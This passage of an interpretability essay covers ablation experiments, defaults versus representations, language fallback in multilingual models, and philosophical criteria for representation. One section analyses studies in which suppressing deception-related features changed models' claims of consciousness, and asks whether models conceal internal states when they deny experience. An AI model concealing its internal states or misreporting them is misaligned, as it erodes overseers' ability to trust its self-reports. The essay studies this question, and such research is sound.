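When the same study zeroed all the special units in all 12 layers, the loss rose by 5.16 nats, whereas the effects of zeroing them one layer at a time summed to about 3.5 nats. This excess suggests that layers can partly compensate for each other. But zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary units also raised the loss by 4.63 nats by the end of training, so much of the damage wasn't specific to the special units. Their outputs can't be negative, so zeroing them also removed a positive average that the rest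 of the network may have relied on.

Self-repair can also hide a feature. Later components compensate for the ablation, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found. In both cases, a small effect from one ablation is weak evidence that the feature is absent.

A constructed example shows why the whole sequence of removals matters. Three units each have the value +1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones. The later layers add the three values, limit the sum to between −1 and +1, multiply the result by 4 and subtract 1.

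| Units set to zero | Margin, plural subject | Margin, singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | −5 |
| 1 | +3 | −5 |
| 2 | +3 | −5 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |

After one or two removals, the units seem irrelevant, but after the third, the model ignores the subject and answers with the singular. In the Italian LSTMs, the conclusion also depended on how many units the experimenters ablated, since ablating two brought accuracy on plural subjects to about chance and ablating ten brought it far below chance.

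An experimenter can also remove a direction gradually, by adding a factor t to the formula for directional ablation:

h(t) = h − t · [v · (h − μ)] v

At t = 0 the state is intact, at t = 1 it is at the average along v, and at t = 2 it is on the opposite side, as in Schiffman's flips. Suppose this direction contributes +2 or −2 to the margin, another carrier of number contributes +0.5 or −0.5, and the constant is −1. The margins are

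plural: 2(1 − t) + 0.5 − 1

singular: −2(1 − t) − 0.5 − 1

At t = 1 the margins are −0.5 and −1.5. The model answers with the singular in both cases, but the gap shows that some information about the subject still reaches the output. The two lines meet at t = 1.25, where the reversed signal cancels the remaining one and the margin equals the constant, −1. We can therefore use the full curve to estimate the default even if the removal at t = 1 is incomplete. This is only an estimate, because a real network's curves may not be straight.

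### Output language as a feature with many values

When grammatical number can only be singular or plural, an ablated model that loses the plural can produce little other than the singular. A multilingual model that loses its signal for French could switch to English, Spanish or any other language it can produce, so the different explanations predict different results.

| What determines the answer | After removing French | After removing Japanese |
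|---|---|---|
| English default | English | English |
| Leftover cues | a related language, such as Spanish | a language with a similar script, such as Chinese |
| Inserted value | the language it came from | the language it came from |
| General damage | nonsense or repetition | nonsense or repetition |

Some studies measure only the loss on existing texts, which can't show what the model would write after an ablation. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the two directions most specific to one language in a given layer. The loss rose much more for texts in that language than for texts in others. They also found redundancy in some layers, where removing two French directions together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the separate effects.

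If we treat every word as belonging to one language, the loss on a French word has two parts:

−log P(word) = −log P(French) − log P(word | French)

If the probability of French falls from 95% to 50%, the loss rises by 0.64 nats, whether the lost probability goes to English or to ten different languages. The loss would also rise if the model kept writing French but chose worse words. An English default is therefore only one of several possible causes of a higher loss.

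Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, likewise found that removing a language's directions from Llama 3.1 8B raised the loss only for that language, except in the case of English, where it changed almost nothing. The strongest English direction they found was hardly active to begin with, so removing it could not have done much. The result is therefore weak evidence that a default language needs no signal of its own. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information about English with general concepts and spreads it over many directions.

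Loss-based measures can improve because the language has changed. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, a 2026 study, exchanged average neuron values between Hindi and English. In Llama-3.2-1B, some of the resulting texts had lower perplexity, which normally means that a text is more predictable to the model, because many had switched from Hindi to fluent English. The switch to English isn't evidence of a default, because the experiment had inserted English values. Those values don't explain why some texts switched to other languages, such as Bengali. Bengali is related to Hindi, so leftover Hindi cues are a plausible cause.

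*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) claims most directly that English is the default. For each layer of two small models, Srivastav looked for the direction that best separated English from Chinese, then set every state's position along that direction to the average. In the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, this reduced the share of Chinese characters in the answers to Chinese prompts from 0.890 to 0.176. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the share fell from 0.934 to 0.26. Since the average lies between the two languages, the shift towards English suggests that the rest of the network is biased towards English.

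These results don't fully support the claim that the models return to English whatever the prompt. The direction contrasts only Chinese with English, so the figures don't show which language the models would use to answer a Japanese or Arabic prompt. For Spanish, removing the direction didn't fully suppress the language. Both models also tended to produce repetitive text when Srivastav steered their last layers, and a low share of Chinese characters doesn't guarantee coherent English.

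Output from another model fits a single default less well. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) deactivated 1,000 neurons that help to move Llama 3 8B's internal state towards the output language. Many answers were nonsense, but others were coherent and in a different language, usually one close to the language of the input. In one case Italian changed to English, which would fit an English default, but in another Japanese changed to Chinese, which wouldn't.

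*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) switched off the neurons for each language in turn in Llama-3.1-8B while the model answered 70 English questions.

| Neurons switched off | Languages that appeared in the answers |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few cases |
| English and French | mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
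| also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some answers remained in English, Spanish or French despite the ablations. Gurgurov and colleagues interpret the pattern as a series of fallbacks, in which the model moves to the next most probable language. But Swedish and Danish share about three quarters of their neurons, and Romance languages also overlap, so switching off French probably weakens Spanish and Italian as well. Because every question was in English, the experiment also can't show whether the fallback depends on the original language.

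Another experiment tested replacement with six simple questions in 21 languages. Switching off the neurons for the question's language and adding the average activations for another language produced an answer in that other language 55.4% of the time. Overwriting the neurons with those averages, instead of adding them, did so 42.8% of the time. Adding preserves the variation that the context causes in these neurons, so two ways of inserting the same language can give rather different results.

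A stronger test for a default would remove each language's signal in turn and count the output languages separately for each original language. An English default would send most of them to English, while leftover cues would keep the answers within groups of related languages. The intact model's preferences are a useful comparison, as are its answers to uninformative inputs in classification. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) compares the probability a model gives to English words and to words of another language in the first three steps of an answer. English words got more probability than Hindi, Spanish, French or German words. If an ablation changes Japanese answers to Chinese in a model with such a preference, the default can't be the whole explanation.

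### Reports of experience after suppressing deception features

The same ambiguity affects a chat model's claim to have subjective experience, which is a far more contested answer. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked seven models to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding the output back into the input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. In six of the models, between 66% and 100% of the answers described an experience. The rate was at most 2% when the first task was instead about Roman history or consciousness as a concept, or when there was no first task.

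Claude 4 Opus was the exception. It reported experience in every trial after the self-referential prompt, but also in every trial without a task and in 82% of trials after the history task. The rate was only 22% after the task about consciousness. Berg and colleagues think that mentioning consciousness triggers a disclaimer that the model learned in training.

Their second experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and sparse autoencoder features labeled as related to deception and roleplay. After the self-referential prompt, they added negative or positive amounts of two to four of these features and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" They ran 50 trials per condition.

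| Measure | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be conscious | 96% | 16% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Claims after the three control prompts | none | none |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common human misconceptions. Berg and colleagues also tried the interventions on violent, sexual, political and other prompts that safety training discourages, and saw little or no systematic change.

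Berg and colleagues argue that a model playing a role to please the user should claim consciousness more often when the roleplay features are stronger. It claimed consciousness less often, so the model may be playing a role when it denies being conscious. Suppressing the same features also went with more truthful answers on unrelated subjects in TruthfulQA, which fits this reading. On this account, suppressing the features allows the model to disclose an internal state that it would otherwise conceal. Berg and colleagues don't claim that the state is conscious.

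Alternatively, the intervention may expose a default learned from human text. People who write about themselves normally describe experiences, so a model trained on their writing should tend to do the same until further training teaches it to deny having any. Weakening the denial would then bring back the human answer without revealing anything about the model's own state. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A model could imitate human self-description without representing the imitation as roleplay, so it needn't activate the deception features. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that this is what happens.

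Results from other interventions make it more plausible that the answer is a default. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) measured how strongly three small chat models attributed a mind to themselves, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average started at 2.18 and rose by 2.57 after an ablation aimed at safety training. Steering the models towards claims of consciousness raised it by 4.76, but this is weaker evidence because the steering directly targets such claims. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists removing a model's refusal direction as one way to amplify reports about its internal state. Weakening a learned reluctance to answer can therefore increase such reports without changing a deception feature.

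The control prompts are a better argument against a simple default. If suppression uncovered a general "yes", we might expect that answer after the history task too. But the effect of suppression could be present without being visible in the answer rates. In log odds, the difference between 96% and 16% is 4.8 nats. If a control prompt lowered both log odds by 9 nats, suppression would still have its full effect, but only about 0.3% of the answers under suppression would be "yes", and 50 trials would most likely contain none. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would show whether the features have no influence after the control prompts. The lack of an effect on violent and sexual prompts is also limited evidence, because training may teach disclaimers about consciousness separately from other refusals.

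The TruthfulQA results are evidence against the simplest form of the human-text explanation. If suppression made the model imitate people more closely in general, the model should repeat more human misconceptions, not fewer. However, the scores are 0.44 under suppression and 0.20 under amplification, and the gap could arise because amplification harms the model. A comparison with the unaltered model is therefore necessary.

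Suppressing a feature with a negative amount also differs from removing it, because it pushes the state away from the feature's direction, possibly beyond any value the model normally produces. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered personality-related features in the same Llama model and found that negative amounts sometimes had the wrong effect, such as increasing narcissism when they should have decreased it. The study used only five samples per condition, so this result is a reason to be cautious about suppression but not enough to rule it out.

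Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, looked for concealment without changing the models. They trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal state whether the true answer to a question was "yes" or "no". The training data included cases where instructions forced the model to answer wrongly, so that the classifiers would learn to distinguish the true answer from the model's output. The models, which ranged from 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, attributed sentience to humans and denied it for themselves. The classifiers gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful.

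The control questions about humans show that the classifiers don't answer "no" to everything about sentience. But the classifiers may have learned that "no" is usually right when a question attributes a human trait to a language model, as some training questions about impossible abilities did. Kaiser and Enderby also asked their questions without the self-referential prompt, so they would have missed a state that only this prompt produces.

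To tell disclosure from a default answer, researchers would have to vary the supposed internal state while keeping the suppression constant. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows one way to do this. Its experiments inserted a pain-related state that changed a model's behaviour, and probes could still detect the state where the answer formed. The model could also learn to name the state without error. Yet its reports exceeded those in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

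Applying the test to the experiment by Berg and colleagues would mean inserting a known state in half of the trials and asking the same question in all of them, with the deception features suppressed throughout. If suppression lets the model disclose the state, reports should become more frequent mainly when the state is present. If suppression exposes a default, they should become equally frequent with and without the state, just as a singular default produces "greets" after both "boy" and "boys". A second check would use questions whose typical human answer is false for a language model, such as whether it has a body or had a childhood. Suppression should increase "yes" answers to these questions too if it exposes a default learned from human text, but there is no reason to expect this increase if it lets the model disclose a real internal state.

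## When a default counts as a representation

A network with a one-sided plural unit can produce "greets" in two ways. After a singular subject, the unit normally stays near zero. After a plural subject, it is near zero only if something has gone wrong or an experimenter has set it to zero. The later layers receive the same value in both cases, so does that value represent "singular"?

Whether a default counts as a representation depends partly on how we define "representation". In machine learning, the word often covers any internal state of a network, which would make the question trivial. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve it for states that stand for something and help to explain behaviour.

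### Three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophers' notion into three criteria that researchers can test on a language model. Millière and Buckner (2024) summarize them in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*:

- Information: the internal state carries information about the feature.
- Use: the state influences the model's behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task.
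- Misrepresentation: the model can get the feature wrong.

Millière and Buckner note that an ordinary probe provides evidence only for the first of Harding's criteria. Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory of representation rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, so they can't settle every dispute about what a network represents.

Harding measures information as mutual information. If Z is the subject's number and h the internal state, then

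I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, the average uncertainty about the subject's number, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state. In the constructed one-sided model, the number unit is 4 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones. When singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit and the unit's value leaves no uncertainty, so the unit carries 1 bit. A two-sided unit with the values +2 and −2 also carries 1 bit. By this measure, zero can be as informative as any other value, provided that other sentences produce a different value.

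If we test only singular subjects, the unit is always 0, so it carries no information about number even in an intact network. Harding defines representation relative to a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. The same unit could therefore represent number on one test set and not on another.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that a representation should explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps with any route through the city. This objection is persuasive for an inactive unit. Its inactivity is informative because the unit would have been active after a plural subject, whether or not the test includes one.

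### Marked and unmarked values

Linguists have faced a similar question. In a book published in 1939, Nikolai Trubetzkoy classified the contrasts between speech sounds. In a privative opposition, one member has a property, called the mark, that the other lacks. The vocal cords vibrate for "b" but not for "p", so "b" has the mark. In an equipollent opposition, each member has a property that the other lacks. For example, we make "p" with the lips and "t" with the tongue.

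The distinction also applies to grammar. *Markedness*, a set of lecture slides, contrasts English "car" and "car-s", where only the plural has an ending, with Zulu "umu-ntu" (person) and "aba-ntu" (people), where the singular and plural each have a prefix. A one-sided plural unit resembles the English noun, and a two-sided unit resembles the Zulu one. The English LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied had one one-sided unit for singular and another for plural. Each is privative by itself, but together they form an equipollent pair.

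A network doesn't have to encode number the way the language marks it. Italian has different endings for the singular "ragazzo" and the plural "ragazzi", yet the top-ranked number unit was one-sided in most of the Italian LSTMs. English verbs reverse the pattern of English nouns, since the singular "greets" has an ending and the plural "greet" doesn't.

Roman Jakobson held that a marked form indicates that a property is present, while an unmarked form leaves open whether it is. In "The cow is a domestic animal", the singular refers to cows in general, and number is irrelevant. In "The cow is in the garden", the same form means exactly one cow. Number may not be the best example of Jakobson's principle, because the plural can also leave number open. A parent with one child would answer "yes" to "Do you have children?" Still, an inactive plural unit can be read in the same two ways as the singular,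 either as "not plural" or as indicating nothing about number.

### Does an intact silent unit represent the singular?

The first argument for counting a default as a representation is based on the Use criterion. After a singular subject, the one-sided model gives the singular verb a probability of 73%. If we raise the unit from 0 to 2, halfway between its usual values, this probability falls to 27%. The singular answer therefore depends on the unit staying low.

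The unit's zero activation adds nothing to the margin, whatever its weight, but it still counts as a direct cause of the margin on the interventionist account of causation that Millière and Buckner describe. On that account, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

The position of zero is also arbitrary. The one-sided and two-sided models behave identically and differ only in how they divide the margin between the unit and the constant, so it would be odd if only one of them represented the singular.

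The argument against counting the default as a representation is that nothing in the one-sided model stands for the singular specifically. The unit detects plural subjects, and it may be just as inactive before any subject has appeared. Its inactivity could then mean only "no plural subject". If every test sentence has either a singular or a plural subject, that meaning always coincides with "singular". Harding accepts that when an experimenter can't separate two correlated properties, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

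Some English sentences could help to show whether a network represents singular nouns or only the absence of a plural subject. In "That she left early is surprising", the subject of "is" is a clause rather than a singular noun, but it still takes a singular verb. If the plural unit is inactive here and no other unit responds as it does to "the boy", "no plural subject" is the better description of what the network encodes. A signal that is active after "the boy" but not after the clause would be evidence that the network represents singular nouns as such. Neuron 2069 in Gemma 2B, which has negative values after singular subjects, would be a good unit to test.

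Counting inactivity as representation could also mean that every inactive unit in a network represents the absence of whatever it detects, at every word. Yetman avoids this problem by requiring a state to play a causal role in behaviour related to the feature. The map of Toronto also carries information about which ink the printer had available, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody's route depends on it. Similarly, the plural unit's inactivity can represent number when the network has to choose a verb, but not where number makes no difference.

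The two sides disagree less than they seem to if we ask what the unit represents instead of what its zero represents. For Harding, the whole pattern of states across the inputs mainly carries the information, and a single state is informative only relative to a way of decoding that pattern. On this view, the one-sided unit represents grammatical number, and zero is its value for the singular. The critics are still right that the model has no separate "singular unit" to ablate, but the lack of one doesn't show that the model can't represent a subject as singular.

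### Silence forced by an ablation

A silent smoke alarm is evidence that there is no smoke, because the alarm would sound if there were. Without its battery, the alarm is silent whether or not there is smoke. Similarly, an inactive plural unit in the intact model rules out a plural subject. If an experimenter sets the unit to zero in every sentence, its value is constant, so its mutual information with grammatical number is zero.

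In "The boy near the car", the unit is 0 anyway, so ablating it changes nothing in the network and the verb keeps the same probability. But before the ablation the 0 carried information, because the unit would have had a different value if the subject had been "boys". After the ablation it is 0 for either subject and carries none. Whether the 0 represents anything therefore depends on what would have happened with another subject. Some people may find it implausible that a state can stop representing something without changing, but we can't tell the two cases apart by looking only at this one sentence, just as we can't tell from an alarm's silence whether it has a battery.

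*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates claims about how an input produces an internal state from claims about how that state affects the output. Ablation removes the input's effect on the state but not the state's effect on the output. The later layers still produce a singular verb when the state is set to zero, so the ablated model keeps giving definite answers. Anyone who concludes from these answers that the ablated model represents the singular is ignoring that the input no longer affects the state.

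When the ablated model produces "greets" after "The boys near the car", it may be misrepresenting number or not representing it at all. Harding distinguishes the two by looking at the whole pattern of states. If the pattern carries no information about number, the model has no representation of number that could be wrong. The model misrepresents number only if the pattern does carry that information and a particular state makes the later layers treat the sentence as having the wrong number. The answer therefore depends on how many sentences the ablation affects.

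| Case | Does it carry information about number? | What a wrong singular verb after "boys" would be |
|---|---|---|
| Intact plural unit that fails to become active | yes, across all sentences | a misrepresentation |
| Plural unit set to zero in this sentence only | yes, across the other sentences | a misrepresentation |
| Plural unit set to zero in every sentence | no | an error without a representation |
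| Constant that favours the singular | no | an error without a representation |

Zeroing the unit for a single sentence resembles an ordinary malfunction. Harding counts a state as incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to process the input as though the input had a label it lacks. This can happen when an earlier part of the system produces the wrong state.

The constant in the last row is the default. Because it is the same in every sentence, it can't represent the number of any particular subject, even though it produces the singular verb whenever the plural unit is inactive. It may reflect word frequency, as the English LSTM's output bias did, but then it would at most represent how common the verb forms are.

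### Where Harding's tests need care

To test for misrepresentation, Harding proposes correcting the state so that the probes' predictions move towards the true label, without changing their predictions for other features. If the output improves in the expected way, the original state was a misrepresentation. In the one-sided model, we would set the unit to 4 after "boys" and see "greets" change to "greet".

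This correction works equally well if the unit is zero in every sentence, even though there is then no representation to correct. The experimenter therefore has to check for information first by training a new probe on the ablated states.

Taking the corrected value from another plural sentence, as in activation patching, assumes that the model's state for that sentence represents it correctly. Harding points out that this state might itself be a misrepresentation, even if the sentence is labeled correctly.

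The test can also show that a wrong answer doesn't come from a misrepresentation. The English LSTM's long-range units almost always held the right grammatical number even when the verb was wrong, so correcting those units would change little, and most of these errors must come from elsewhere.

Harding's Use criterion requires an ablation that makes every successful probe less certain about the feature, counting only probes that plausibly decode the state as the later layers do. Zeroing a one-sided unit fails this condition. The earlier probe for this unit is 98% certain of its answer at both 4 and 0 (an entropy of 0.13 bits), so zeroing changes the label without adding uncertainty. Setting the unit to 2 raises the entropy to 1 bit and satisfies the condition. Checking the probe's certainty in each sentence can therefore reveal an accidental replacement that we would miss if we only checked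 that the unit no longer distinguishes singular from plural subjects.

Harding also requires the output to become worse "in an expected way". One of the paper's anonymous referees suggested the example of a model that, after "the man with the children", gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an ablation changes these to 50% each, the model probably used the subject's number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the ablation has changed the tense, which isn't evidence that the model used the subject's number.

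A strong default complicates the first half of this example. If the model prefers the singular whenever it lacks evidence, a successful ablation could leave "is" at 99% after "the man" and raise it from 1% to 99% after "the men". The model would then be more certain than the referee's example leads us to expect, even though it used the subject's number before the ablation. Experimenters should therefore expect the same probabilities after both subjects, whatever those are, because they would miss this case if they waited for a 50–50 split.

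### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Some philosophers would drop the third criterion. Yetman argues that the same representation can lead to reliable success or reliable failure, depending on how the system uses it. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, but still has a map. An inaccurate map can also work well if only the highways are right and the driver never leaves them. Accuracy and error therefore don't explain success and failure by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the criterion as redundant for its own purposes.

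The opposite worry is that a theory based on information leaves no room for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. If representation required information in this sense, nothing could be misrepresented. Mutual information allows for error because it is an average over many inputs. On a balanced test, a unit that indicates the wrong number in 5% of singular and 5% of plural sentences still carries about 0.71 bits, so its errors can count as misrepresentations.

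This dispute affects what we call a unit that is silent after "boys" in a single sentence. It doesn't affect what we call a unit that is zero in every sentence, because Yetman's account also requires information. Yetman adds that the information must enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the surrounding conditions. An ablated model that always answers "greets" is robust in this sense, but it has no information about the subject's number to use.

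Real ablations are rarely this complete. The English LSTM still had some access to the subject's number after losing its plural unit. In such a network, the zeroed unit no longer represents number, but the state as a whole may still do so. If the network then produces a singular verb after "boys", the whole state could be misrepresenting the number, or the remaining units could represent it correctly but influence the verb less than the attractor or the default does. To find out which, an experimenter would have to test whether the remaining units carry information about number and whether the network uses it, and then correct those units to see whether the verb changes.
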